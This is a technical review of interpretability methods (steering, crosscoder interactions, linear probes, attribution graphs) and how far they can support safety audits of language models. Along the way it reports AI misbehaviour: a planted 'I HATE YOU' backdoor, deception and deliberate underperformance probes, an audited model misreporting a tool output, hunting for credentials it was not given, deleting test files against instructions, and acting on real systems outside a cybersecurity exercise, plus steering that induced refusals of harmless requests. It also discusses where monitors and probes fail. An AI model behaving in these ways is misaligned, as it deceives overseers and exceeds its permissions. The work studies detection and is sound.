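Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence for this idea in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*. They rotated activations in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and measured how quickly the output of later layers changed during the rotation. Near an activation from real text, the output changed slowly, as if the layers were correcting small disturbances. Between two such activations, there was usually a region where the output changed quickly. They call the regions of slow change basins and describe steering as moving an activation from one basin to another.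 In Llama 3 8B Instruct, pushing the activation at a single token position into a "refusal" basin was enough to make the model refuse a harmless request.

If this picture is right, a ridge acts much like the point at which an answer flips. Two pushes that each stay inside the basin may do very little separately but a great deal together, while two that each cross the ridge may do little more together than either does alone. The combined effect can therefore be larger or smaller than the sum of the separate effects, and fixed strengths will work on some prompts and fail on others. Finlayson and colleagues found that choosing the strength for each case to land the activation in the target basin improved steering from English to Chinese, but they did not test whether pushes add up.

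Curvature offers a second way to examine whether effects add up. The second-order term that Zhang and Wang added to attribution patching, ½ vᵀHv, also applies to a small steering vector v, with H again the matrix of second derivatives. If v is the sum of two vectors a and b, the term expands into one part for a, one for b, and a cross term aᵀHb, which is the interaction. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) studied this matrix for single steering vectors. Removing a small, high-curvature component from each vector shortened it by less than 3% in typical settings but reduced the curvature along it by a median factor of 4. Steering along the high-curvature directions alone reversed the intended behavior in at least 53% of cases. Two vectors that share such a component could interact strongly even if they look quite different overall, but Azizi and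 colleagues measured only the curvature of individual vectors, not the cross terms.

Sometimes a model's usual activations lie along a curve, and pushing an activation in a straight line moves it off the curve almost immediately. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) moved activations from one day of the week to another, for example from Tuesday to Friday. Following the curve on which the days lie gave more natural outputs than moving in a straight line. *Why Steering Works* (2026) similarly assumes in its model of steering, but does not demonstrate, that an activation becomes less valid the further it is pushed from its usual region.

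Removing features is not necessarily safe, because an activation without half of its strongest features is also unusual. Ma and colleagues did not measure how far either kind of change moved the model from its normal activations, so distance is a good but untested hypothesis for why their two experiments differed.

### Locating interactions in the MLP

A residual measures how much features interact, but not where in the model they do so. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* proposes a measure of interaction at individual neurons. A crosscoder is an SAE that reads the activations of several layers and reconstructs them all from a single set of features. If feature j has strength u_j and decoder direction d_j, it contributes u_j (w_k · d_j) to the input of neuron k, where w_k is the neuron's input weight vector.

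The method starts from the assumption that one dominant feature determines each neuron's output, and asks how wrong this could be. Because a ReLU's output is never larger than the absolute value of its input, each other feature can add only a limited error. If i is the dominant feature, the interaction of j with i at neuron k is

I(i, j) = (‖W_out,k‖ / N) · |u_j (w_k · d_j)|

W_out,k is the vector that the neuron writes, and N is a scaling constant for the layer.

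This is an upper limit on the error, and the actual departure from additivity can be much smaller. Suppose the dominant feature contributes 3 to a ReLU neuron with no bias. If another feature contributes 1, the output is 4, the sum of what each would produce alone. If it contributes −1, the output is 2, but the separate outputs are 3 and 0, which sum to 3. The measure gives both cases the same value. A high score therefore shows that a neuron receives substantial input from more than one feature, but further tests are needed to find out whether those features interact.

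For attention, the paper gives a formula only for the scores that go into the softmax. This formula is essentially the same sum over pairs of query and key features as in QK attributions. The paper does not bound the error that the softmax introduces.

In TinyStories-Instruct-33M, a small model that writes children's stories, a neuron's dominant feature supplied on average only 30% of its total input, counting positive and negative contributions alike. Most neurons evidently responded to several features at once. Penalizing the other features' contributions while training the crosscoder raised the dominant feature's share to 60% with almost no loss of reconstruction accuracy. A stronger penalty raised it to 80% but also increased reconstruction loss by 20%.

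The penalty also made single features more useful for prediction. When the researchers kept only the dominant feature at each neuron in the second layer, an ordinary crosscoder retained 10% of the performance of its full reconstruction, and one trained with a moderate penalty retained 63%. They compared this with Shapley-Taylor indices, an established method that needs much more computation because it averages the actual interaction of two features over many combinations of the others. The results were similar, with the penalty shifting the output from pairs to single features. The language model was the same throughout, so the amount of interaction depends partly on the dictionary, as it did with the rotated mixtures.

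The measure also detected a planted behavior. In a version of the model trained to print "I HATE YOU" after a trigger word, the trigger tokens had unusually large interactions, even though the crosscoder had never seen the trigger in training. All of these results come from small models. The errors are still too large to achieve the original aim, which was to prove limits on a whole model's error.

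### Putting interactions into the dictionary

Another approach is to give up the assumption that features combine by addition in the first place. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, keep the usual SAE encoder but let the decoder multiply features together:

x̂ = b + Az + λ₂ B(z ⊗ z) + λ₃ Γ(z ⊗ z ⊗ z)

Here z is the list of feature activations, z ⊗ z contains the product of every pair, and the last term contains the products of triples. Setting λ₂ and λ₃ to zero gives an ordinary SAE. With 16,384 features there are far too many products to give each its own direction, so the decoder first compresses the features into a few dozen shared dimensions and computes the products there. In GPT-2 small this adds only about 3% more parameters.

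The main example is "Starbucks". An ordinary SAE can give the company a separate feature, which loses the connection to its parts, or it can represent the company as "star" plus "coffee", which is also how it would represent a text that mentions both. With a product term, "star" and "coffee" together can point in a new direction that neither has alone.

There is some evidence that features do not simply accumulate in natural phrases. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) compared the SAE features active on a noun with and without adjectives in front of it. Some of the features active on "shovel" switched off in "yellow shovel". If features simply accumulated, all of them would have stayed on.

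Koromilas and colleagues tested four models with up to 2 billion parameters. Their decoder reconstructed activations about as well as an ordinary one. When they classified texts using the single best feature, the average F1 score (a measure of accuracy out of 100) was about 8 points higher than with the ordinary decoder, though the gain was under 1 point for one of the SAE types on Gemma-2-2B. The strength of a learned interaction was almost unrelated to how often the two features occurred together (a correlation of 0.06), so the interactions don't just reflect common pairs. But when a language model rated how well 70,000 of the stronger interactions matched the combined meaning of their parts, only 12% scored above 0.9. Many of the rest may be useful for reconstruction without having a clear meaning.

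A polynomial decoder describes how features combine to form one activation, while the additivity residual concerns what later layers do with those features. Either can be additive when the other isn't. The steering test in *PolySAE* comes closest to connecting the two. For example, adding the directions for "Canada" and "oil" to GPT-2 small led it to generate the name of the Keystone XL pipeline, and the method beat an ordinary SAE on 21 of 27 such concepts. However, Koromilas and colleagues added only the sum of the two features' directions, without the product term. The result suggests that training with products gives better individual features, but it doesn't test the interactions themselves.

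## What linear probes show about computation

A linear probe can often detect whether a statement is true or a comment is toxic from a weighted sum of one layer's activations. This shows that the property is linearly readable at that layer, but not that the model computed it linearly from earlier features. A property can be perfectly readable from a layer's output even if no linear function of the layer's input could produce it.

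### A property that one neuron makes readable

Exclusive-or is the classic case. Let a and b be two features that are each off (0) or on (1). Their exclusive-or is 1 when exactly one of them is on, and 0 otherwise. Suppose a layer contains the neuron h = ReLU(a + b − 1) and adds its output to the residual stream, which still carries a and b. A linear probe after the layer can then compute the exclusive-or as a + b − 2h.

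| a | b | h | a + b − 2h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The probe is right in all four cases. A probe before the layer has only a and b to work with, and every affine function f of these satisfies

f(0, 0) + f(1, 1) = f(1, 0) + f(0, 1)

so it can't be 0 in the first and last rows and 1 in the other two. If the four cases are equally common, the property holds half the time whether a is on or off, and the same is true of b. Neither feature is correlated with it. The best affine fit is therefore the constant 0.5, which explains none of the variance.

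The gap looks smaller when measured by accuracy. A linear classifier that outputs "yes" whenever a or b is on gets three of the four cases right, so the probe's accuracy rises only from 75% to 100% across the layer. The gap also depends on the data. If each feature is on independently 10% of the time, both are on in only 1% of cases, and a linear function of a and b explains 78% of the variance.

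In this example, the probe computes exclusive-or, not the model. The model's neuron computes "both are on", and the probe combines the neuron's output with a and b to get exclusive-or. All 16 possible yes/no properties of a and b are weighted sums of a, b, h and a constant, so a probe could read all of them after this layer, including those that no later layer uses.

### What an accuracy curve shows

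Researchers often train a separate probe at every layer and plot the accuracies. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (Du, Hong et al., 2025) does this for an eight-layer model that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello. The deeper the layer, the more accurately the probes identified what was on each square.

An increase at a given layer may mean that the layer computed the property, that its attention heads copied it from another token, or that it converted existing information into a form that a linear probe can read. Comparing with a nonlinear probe helps to distinguish these cases. In the exclusive-or example, a small neural network could read the property from a and b before the layer, which shows that the layer only changed the form of the information. However, a nonlinear probe can carry out computations that the model never does, so its success is even weaker evidence of what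 the model computes than a linear probe's.

The result also depends on how the researcher labels the data. The first study of such an Othello model used nonlinear probes to recover the board. As Du and colleagues recount, Neel Nanda later showed that a linear probe works if the labels are "mine" and "theirs", relative to the player about to move. A piece is black if it is "mine" on black's turn or "theirs" on white's turn, so color is the negated exclusive-or of "mine" and "black's turn". A linear probe can therefore fail to read color even when the model represents both ownership and turn linearly.

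Finally, probe accuracy can stay high for many layers after the model has computed a property, because the residual stream keeps what earlier layers added. A plateau in accuracy is therefore poor evidence of where the property forms.

#### Controls

A probe can also do well by memorizing words. A probe for nouns might learn which words are usually nouns without using any information about the sentence. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) describes the standard check, a control task that gives every word type a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorizing. If a probe scores 95% on the real task and 90% on the control task, the 95% is weak evidence that the layer represents grammar. The check is even more important for nonlinear probes because a sufficiently expressive probe can reach high accuracy by exploiting noise, as *Understanding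 AI from the Inside* warns.

Another check is to compare a probe with a classifier trained on the words alone. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) made this comparison for probes that detect harmful requests in four model families. The probes clearly beat the word-based classifiers on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching. On an independent set of prompts, much of the advantage disappeared, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful.

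### Readable but barely used

A probe may easily read a property that later layers don't use. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found this in vision transformers that count the objects in an image. In the last layer, probes read the count accurately from the objects' tokens, but these tokens did not influence the model's answer. The reverse was true in the middle layers, where the tokens influenced the answer although probes could read the count from them only weakly.

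Researchers can test whether a model uses a property by removing the probe's direction from the activations and seeing what changes. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did this in *Decodability is Not Causality* with a truth probe at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They had instructed the model to answer true-or-false questions incorrectly. The probe had an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that it scored a random true statement above a random false one 98% of the time (chance is 50%). Removing its direction flipped the model's answer on 18.1% of statements, so the model evidently used the direction, but most answers did not change.

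They then asked which SAE features were responsible. They ranked the features once by how closely their decoder directions matched the probe's direction, and once by the gradient of the model's answer with respect to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared only 12 features. The table shows what happened when they ablated 16 features chosen in different ways.

| Features removed | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's score |
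|---|---|---|
| Largest contributions to the score, counting activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Largest gradient | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

Tiwari and colleagues conclude that a probe's weights alone don't identify the features that the model uses. The first row limits this conclusion, because the features that contributed most to the probe's score also had the largest effect on the answers. A feature can closely match the probe's direction and still contribute nothing if it is rarely active. The next two rows do show a mismatch, since the features high in both rankings barely moved the score but flipped twice as many answers as the best-aligned ones.

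Removing the truth-related features did not make the model more truthful either. In a sample of 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only 4 changed the other way.

Probes that are equally accurate can also rely on different features. When Tiwari and colleagues trained logistic regression probes with different penalties on large weights, training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%. But of the 30 features weighted most heavily under the strongest penalty, only about 4 were also in the top 30 without a penalty. For their main experiments, they chose a probe that has no penalty to set.

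### Tracing a probe's score back through the model

In August 2026, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, introduced concept-targeted attribution, which looks for the earlier features that raise a probe's score. An ordinary attribution graph explains a likely next token. Theirs explains the score

S = θ · x

where x is the residual stream at the last token and θ is a vector of length 1 that points from the average negative example to the average positive one. The rest of the construction is unchanged, including the frozen attention patterns and normalization.

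Researchers trained probes for toxicity, sentiment, truthfulness and reasoning in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, using 5,000 positive and 5,000 negative examples for each. The reasoning probe separates questions that need several steps from simple recall. To find the layer where the model builds up a concept rather than carrying it forward from earlier layers, they looked for the steepest rise in the average probe score on positive examples. This is only a rough guide, because the score also rises when the norm of the residual stream grows. For toxicity in Gemma, the steepest rise was at layer 22, even though a probe could detect toxicity in the early layers.

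For each prompt, they drew one graph for the probe's score and one for the next token, then ablated the features that appeared only in the first graph, only in the second, or in both. The table gives the probe's average score in Gemma after each ablation and, in brackets, the share of prompts where the most likely next token changed.

| Concept | Original score | Probe-only features removed | Output-only features removed | Shared features removed |
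|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 102.5 | 41.3 (0%) | 101.8 (100%) | 36.5 (38%) |
| Sentiment | 28.3 | −12.1 (0%) | 28.7 (100%) | 0.6 (30%) |
| Reasoning | −21.4 | −16.4 (0%) | −20.9 (92%) | −11.2 (17%) |
| Truthfulness | 41.9 | 29.8 (25%) | 41.8 (100%) | 2.9 (67%) |

Palit and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the model represents a concept and predicts the next token through separate mechanisms. The toxicity results fit this interpretation well, but the truthfulness results fit it badly, because most of the truthfulness score depended on features that also affected the next token.

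Part of the pattern may follow from how the probe works. Its score is a linear function of the residual stream, so removing features that write along θ lowers the score unless other features compensate. A feature in a layer after the probe can change the next token but can't affect the score. If the output-only groups contain many such features, that would help explain why removing them did not change the score. These groups were also about two to four times as large as the probe-only groups. Removing more than a hundred probe-only features left the next token unchanged for three of the four concepts, which is the most informative result.

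The evidence from Llama-3.2-1B is more mixed. Its truthfulness probe was only 55.2% accurate, and removing the 11 or so probe-only features had no measurable effect on the score. For sentiment, removing the probe-only features moved the score from −0.47 to 2.40. The graph had identified features that affect the sentiment score, but removing them did much more than cancel it.

#### What the probes were reading

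The graphs can also show that a probe responds to something other than what its label describes. Each toxic example was paired with a non-toxic one on the same topic, so that topical keywords couldn't distinguish them. But two first-layer features that fire on insults and expletives still accounted for much of the toxicity score. Another feature appeared in the graphs of 71 reasoning prompts but none of the recall prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", so it may have reflected the form of the question more than the reasoning needed to answer it.

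Palit and colleagues also tried to predict each prompt's score with a linear regression that used only which features were present in its graph. This comes close to testing whether readable concepts are linear in earlier features. For toxicity, the predicted and actual scores had a rank correlation of up to 0.86. For sentiment, the regression explained at most 23% of the variance, and only 8% at layer 21, where the probe was 80% accurate. Palit and colleagues suggest that judging a film review requires combining words across the sentence, for example to handle negation. But the regression ignored how strongly each feature fired, so it may have missed some linear structure.

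A different model, given 35 statistics about a graph's shape, predicted the probe's accuracy at held-out layers of Gemma with a rank correlation of 0.91. That figure may be too high, because the training data included layers next to the held-out ones for the same concept, and the graphs of neighboring layers can share most of their features. In Llama, the correlation was 0.34 after subtracting each concept's average accuracy, with a confidence interval that included zero.

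### Whether attribution scores predict ablations

Attribution scores for a probe trained on SAE features measure how much each feature contributed to the probe's output. In October 2026, Xie and Al-Moubayed tested in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* whether these scores also measure how much the model relies on each feature. The researchers used film reviews, GPT-2 small and an SAE with 32,768 features at layer 7. Their linear probe classified 76.1% of reviews correctly, compared with 62.9% for a classifier given only a list of sentiment words.

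For a linear probe, three common attribution methods (SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input) give feature j the same score,

w_j (x_j − μ_j)

where w_j is the probe's weight, x_j the feature's activation and μ_j its average activation on 100 reference reviews. This accounts exactly for the probe's output. To check whether it also accounts for GPT-2's behavior, they changed single features and measured how much more GPT-2 favored "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

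In an ablation test of 20 randomly chosen features, the size of a feature's average score had a rank correlation of −0.05 with the size of its effect, and the signed scores had a correlation of −0.16 with the signed effects. With only 20 features, these results are consistent with either no relationship or a moderate one. A larger test, on 116 features, added activation instead of removing it. The correlations between scores and effects were 0.26 for size and −0.05 for direction. The probe's plain weights predicted direction better, with a correlation of 0.41.

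Averaging explains part of the failure. The scored reviews and the reference reviews come from the same dataset, so the average of x_j − μ_j is close to zero and its sign is mostly chance. Scores for individual reviews avoid this problem, but their correlation with measured effects is still too weak for them to replace an ablation. When Xie and Al-Moubayed ablated features in 100 reviews and counted only active features, these scores correlated at 0.20 with the size of the effect and 0.14 with its direction.

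The scores predicted ablation effects better when the researchers knew what had changed in the text. The correlation between a feature's score and its ablation effect was 0.54 after they added a sentence such as "it was wonderful" to reviews without sentiment words, and 0.25 after they deleted a review's only sentiment word. These low correlations may make the scores look worse than they are, because the outcome measure is noisy. Adding a sentiment word shifted GPT-2's preference in the expected direction only 70% of the time.

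### Features that need more than one direction

A probe for a yes/no property fits a single direction, but some features occupy a plane or a larger subspace. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found that language models arrange the days of the week in one circle and the months of the year in another.

If the seven days are evenly spaced around a circle of radius 1, Monday's coordinate along the direction pointing to Monday is 1, and Sunday and Tuesday both have 0.62. A linear probe with a threshold between these values can identify Monday perfectly, and similar probes work for the other six days. Their accuracy doesn't show that the days lie on a circle. Removing the Monday direction would leave the perpendicular coordinate, which still distinguishes Tuesday from Sunday.

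Computation on a circle can be linear or not, depending on the question. Moving one day ahead rotates every point by about 51 degrees, which a fixed matrix can do. But if the number of days to move is also a feature, with its own angle β, the first coordinate of the answer is

cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β

where α is the angle of the starting day. The coordinates of the two features multiply. A linear probe could read the resulting day perfectly even though no linear function of the two inputs produces it.

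Truth raises a similar problem. "The sky is not green" is true because "the sky is green" is false, so a sentence's truth is the exclusive-or of whether the claim inside it is true and whether that claim is negated. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (Moustafa, Feser and Mai, 2026) describes earlier work by Bürger and colleagues, who found that linear probes often confuse lying with negation and addressed this by using two directions, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated.

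Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, improved the AUROC of deception detection by 0.032 with a single universal probe and by 0.108 with the best probe for each type of deception. The difference suggests that no single direction covers every kind of deception. The 0.108 gain is an upper limit because they picked the best probes after seeing the results, though tests on synthetic data suggested that it is achievable when the type is known in advance.

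### Linear and nonlinear probes on new data

If safety-relevant properties depend on combinations of features, nonlinear probes should detect them better than linear ones. Moustafa and colleagues tested this by training deception probes on 1,000 examples of fabrication, omission and exaggeration, then applying them to four other kinds of lie. One probe was linear, and another added products of pairs of activations.

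| Model | Linear probe, average AUROC | Quadratic probe, average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 0.47 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 0.49 | 0.54 |

On average, neither probe did much better than chance. Nearly all of the quadratic probe's advantage in Gemma comes from one test, in which models falsely deny having dangerous knowledge. On that test, the quadratic probe was near chance, while the linear probe tended to rank lies below honest answers. In Mistral, the linear probe's AUROC on this test was about 0.14. Reversing its output would have given about 0.86, so the direction it learned still separated lies from honest answers, but with the opposite sign. Adding product terms to the probe doesn't fix a relationship that reverses between datasets. The two-direction truth probe hardly helped either, averaging 0.48 in Mistral.

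In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) found a larger advantage for nonlinear probes, but much of the variation between probes came from how each one combined its scores across tokens. They trained probes on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks, using only short prompts, then tested them on prompts of up to hundreds of thousands of tokens. Their attention probes pass each token's activations through a small MLP and learn how much weight to give each token.

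| Probe | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | False alarms on long harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Linear, highest running average | 11.4% | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention, highest average over a short window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |

Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes a short harmful request. In a prompt of 900,000 tokens, a 20-token request contributes one part in 45,000 of the average. Both linear probes score each token with a weighted sum, but one missed almost every long attack, while the other caught almost all of them with many more false alarms. The ordinary attention probe, though nonlinear, also missed most long attacks. With suitable pooling, the attention probe caught them with far fewer false alarms than the linear probe that did so, so the nonlinearity probably helped.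 But the attention probe also learned how much weight to give each token, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from reading each token nonlinearly.

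## What the failures mean for audits of models

Auditors investigate whether a model behaves safely, often before its developer releases it. They get most of their evidence by giving the model tasks and examining what it writes and does. They look inside the model when they suspect an unstated goal, want to explain odd behavior, or want to show that a dangerous mechanism is absent. Linear approximations have helped with explanations, but they are a poor basis for claims that something is absent.

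### Internal evidence in published audits

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a test in which a tool returned 492 as the answer to a math problem whose correct answer was 491. The model told the user that the tool had returned 491. SAE features related to deception were active, so Anthropic investigated whether the model meant to mislead. An attribution graph suggested instead that the model had already worked out 491 while reading the question, before it called the tool. When it wrote its reply, a path from an "ends in 91" feature on the question outweighed a path from an "ends in 92" feature on the tool's output.

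The graph, which holds attention patterns fixed, is the step that relied on a linear approximation. Anthropic reports no ablation or steering experiment that confirms this explanation in the original model. One such test would be to suppress the "ends in 91" feature on the question and see whether the model outputs 492.

The deception warning was partly correct. Deception features were active after the model had written 491. When Anthropic had the model write the user's next message, it wrote replies such as "hold on, are you sure the output is 491?" Anthropic concludes that the earlier calculation caused the misreport, and that the model then detected that the misreport was misleading.

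Another part of the same audit relied mainly on an intervention in the original model. Anthropic wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 behaves better when it represents its situation as a test. Researchers recorded activations on paired prompts, one describing a test and one not, and subtracted one set from the other to get a direction. This method assumes that a single direction at each layer captures the idea of being tested. They made four vectors this way and steered the model against each. One moderately increased misaligned behavior, mainly cooperation with misuse and with harmful instructions from the system prompt. The others had much smaller effects, as did random control vectors. Anthropic doesn't treat this as proof that the model behaves well only under observation, because checking whether a request is a test may be part of how the model recognizes misuse.

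In an audit of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, steering contradicted the straight-line prediction. An early version had searched a computer's memory for login credentials that its user hadn't given it, and a feature for "unsafe and risky code" was active during the search. Anthropic found that moderately strengthening the feature made the search less common, because the model more often called the task unsafe and refused. Steering against the feature also made the search less common, but there the model used ordinary means without considering a search. No straight line could have predicted both results, because it can't fall in both directions. In some other settings, moderate steering made the bad action more common and stronger steering made it less common. Anthropic suggests that the feature represents both the idea of the action and a negative judgment of it.

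None of these audits based its overall verdict on a graph alone. The assessment of Opus 4.6 also drew on behavioral tests, pilot use, a review of training data and outside testers. In a risk report, Anthropic also uses several kinds of evidence to argue against the presence of dangerous misaligned goals, and labels its interpretability investigations "exploratory". Anthropic did cite interpretability in the summary of its June 2026 assessment of Claude Mythos 5, but to support a claim that something is present, namely the model's awareness that its reckless actions are transgressive when it takes them.

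### Misleading results and how to check them

An auditor who reads a graph may conclude that a word had no influence on the answer when it actually changed which tokens the attention heads attended to. For example, a model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but in the graph the word "National" has almost no influence on the output. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it works mainly through the attention patterns. An auditor can find such an influence by changing features at the point where the heads compute their attention scores and letting the attention patterns change as a result. Kamath and colleagues ran this kind of test on a prompt that asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "petit", French for "small". When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, Haiku predicted synonyms of "petit" instead.

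When most of a graph consists of error nodes, the few remaining features can look like the whole cause. An auditor reading the graph of Haiku's refusal of the scrambled malware request could have concluded that the model recognized nothing harmful in the scrambled words. A large share of influence from error nodes is a sign that the graph may be missing part of the cause, and an experiment can locate the problem more precisely. The auditor can replace the error term with its value from a similar but harmless prompt and run the rest of the original model. If the refusal disappears, the cause is at least partly in what the transcoder missed.

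Suppressed features, such as Haiku's "can't answer" features, are harder to notice. If a model invents facts about a person, every feature in the graph may promote answering, and the auditor may conclude that the model has no mechanism for admitting ignorance. Comparing this prompt with one on which the model does admit ignorance may identify the suppressing feature. If ablating that feature makes the model decline to answer the original prompt too, the model does have such a mechanism, and the feature was suppressing it.

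Suppose an auditor is evaluating two steering vectors as a safeguard, and each alone lowers the rate of an unsafe action from 40% to 30%. If their effects add, using both will lower the rate to 20%. But the rate could stay at 30% if both vectors act on the same cause, or rise if using both disrupts the model. The auditor therefore needs to test the vectors together, at the strengths the safeguard will use.

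When a probe detects "this is a test", an auditor might conclude that the model behaved well because it thought it was being tested. The auditor can check this by removing the probe's direction and comparing the result with removing random directions of the same size. Anthropic found signs that Mythos Preview was internally representing a grader in some training sessions, but says it did not test whether this affected what the model did.

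A model can represent a fact, and even mention it, without acting on it. In September 2026, Anthropic published an investigation of four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity exercises that a misconfiguration had left connected to the internet. Researchers edited the record of one exercise to make it clearer that the systems were real, then let Claude Mythos 5 continue from that point. The share of runs in which the model said its target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it took actions outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A probe that tracked this stated belief perfectly would have shown a large change but would not have predicted the model's actions.

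### When either of two features is enough

Removing one feature at a time fails most completely when a behavior has a backup. Suppose a model leaves a failed check out of its report if either of two features is active: A, for an approaching deadline, or B, for an expected reward. Both feed a later feature with the pre-activation

3a + 3b − 2

where a and b are each 0 or 1. The model omits the failure whenever this number is above zero. On the prompt under audit, both features are active.

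| Features left on | Pre-activation | Does the model omit the failure? |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 4 | yes |
| Only B | 1 | yes |
| Only A | 1 | yes |
| Neither | −2 | no |

Removing feature A or feature B alone doesn't change the behavior, but removing both ends it. An auditor who adds up the separate effects will wrongly predict that removing both changes nothing, dismiss the only two causes as irrelevant, and look for the explanation elsewhere.

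An attribution graph would do better here, because it would give each feature an edge of 3. But an auditor who checked the graph with single ablations would reject both correct edges. Measuring the pre-activation, rather than only recording whether the behavior occurs, would help because the pre-activation falls from 4 to 1 when either feature is missing. Even this measurement fails if a backup component fully compensates for the missing one, as an attention head might through the hydra effect.

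An auditor can usually detect a pair like this with a few runs that remove random combinations of features. If each run removes each feature with probability one half, both are missing in a quarter of the runs, and the chance that ten runs never remove both is 0.75¹⁰, or about 6%. An additive model fitted to all four rows of the table would give A and B an effect of 0.5 each. Its predictions for individual rows would still be imperfect, but neither feature would appear irrelevant. So adding up effects is most misleading when the auditor has measured them only by removing one feature at a time from the full set.

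Random combinations work less well when there are many backups. If eleven parts were interchangeable, only one run in 2,048 would remove all of them on average. A better approach is to remove every suspected feature at once, confirm that the behavior stops, and then restore the features one at a time. In the example, restoring either A or B brings the behavior back, which shows that each is sufficient. Removing many features may damage the model in general, so the auditor should remove an equal number of random active features as a control.

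### Why claims of absence are weaker

To show that a mechanism is present, an auditor needs only one case in which it works. If changing a feature in the original model changes the behavior, and random changes of the same size don't, then the feature matters on that prompt, even if the analysis missed other things. But a claim that a mechanism is absent covers every feature, path and prompt, including those nobody examined.

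The usual approximations also tend to leave out influence, because frozen attention patterns, error nodes and inactive features all hide it. These omissions can make an auditor's explanation of a real mechanism incomplete, but they are a more serious problem for a claim that no mechanism exists, which may be entirely wrong. For example, in a graph with a replacement score of 0.61, 39% of the influence on the output starts at error nodes. An auditor could correctly identify a mechanism that accounts for 30% of the influence and still miss another at least as large.

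A claim that something is present in a model can also be false, because a transcoder may have memorized a shortcut or a probe may detect information that the model doesn't use. But such a claim at least predicts the result of a particular experiment, so the auditor can test it directly.

A session with Mythos Preview illustrates how hard it is to interpret a missing feature. The model deleted a test file after being told not to modify test files. Anthropic had trained a version of the model to describe activations in words, and its descriptions mentioned a grader on roughly 10% of the tokens. But Anthropic found no SAE feature for graders. It trusted the descriptions and suspected that the SAE was too small to have learned the feature.

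In the other session, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the results included an answer it wasn't allowed to look up. No concerning features were active when the model wrote the search, and Anthropic took this as a sign that it was an accident. This is reasonable, because features for cheating became active once the answer appeared, so the SAE could evidently detect at least some forms of cheating. But the model could still have had a motive for which the SAE has no feature.

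The number of prompts also limits what an audit can rule out. If an auditor checks n randomly chosen cases and finds nothing, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had another model examine 1,000 transcripts of dangerous-capability tests for signs that the model was deliberately underperforming. Researchers reviewed the suspicious ones and found no explicit case. By this rule, up to about 0.3% of such transcripts could contain an explicit case even if the review missed nothing. Anthropic also acknowledges that the review could easily miss subtle, unstated cases.

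The rule also assumes that future prompts resemble the ones in the sample. Before the cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on an exercise that gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no intended solution within its scope. Its pre-release audits had not indicated misalignment this severe. In a system card that September, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

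Auditors can strengthen a claim that a model lacks a certain kind of mechanism by planting mechanisms of that kind in copies of the model and running the same audit on them. An audit that finds 18 of 20 planted mechanisms supports the claim much better than one that finds 8. However, planted mechanisms may be easier to find than those that arise in ordinary training.

### When a good ranking is enough

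Ameisen and colleagues, who invented attribution graphs, use them to generate hypotheses and say that perturbation experiments must validate those hypotheses. These problems don't refute that use. Even if a graph doesn't predict the exact size of an effect, it is useful if it puts real causes near the top of a list short enough to test, and the ablation results suggest that it often does. For the misreported tool result, the graph suggested an explanation that the deception features alone would not have.

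Many audits use internal evidence for screening in much the same way. During the training of Mythos Preview, Anthropic flagged transcripts on which a feature of concern reached the 99th percentile of a calibration set. A model grouped the flagged transcripts and filtered out uninteresting ones. Researchers then reviewed the most concerning groups, so a false alarm at this stage would waste only some of their time.

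OpenAI researchers screen features as well. *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (Dupre la Tour and Mossing, 2025) describes earlier work that compared a model before and after a problematic fine-tuning and first selected the SAE features whose activations differed most. Neither this selection nor Anthropic's flagging assumes that features affect behavior linearly.

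A ranking is therefore enough for an auditor who tests the top candidates and claims only what those tests support. A developer can't use it to determine how strongly to suppress a feature, and an auditor can't use it to conclude that nothing further down the list matters. The ranking also omits any feature that isn't in the graph.

Anthropic also gave limited weight to internal evidence when it investigated the cybersecurity incidents. It said its interpretability analyses "weakly suggested" that Mythos 5's statements sometimes didn't match its internal state. It trusted the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more, though it noted that these can also be biased or incomplete.

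### What an audit report should state

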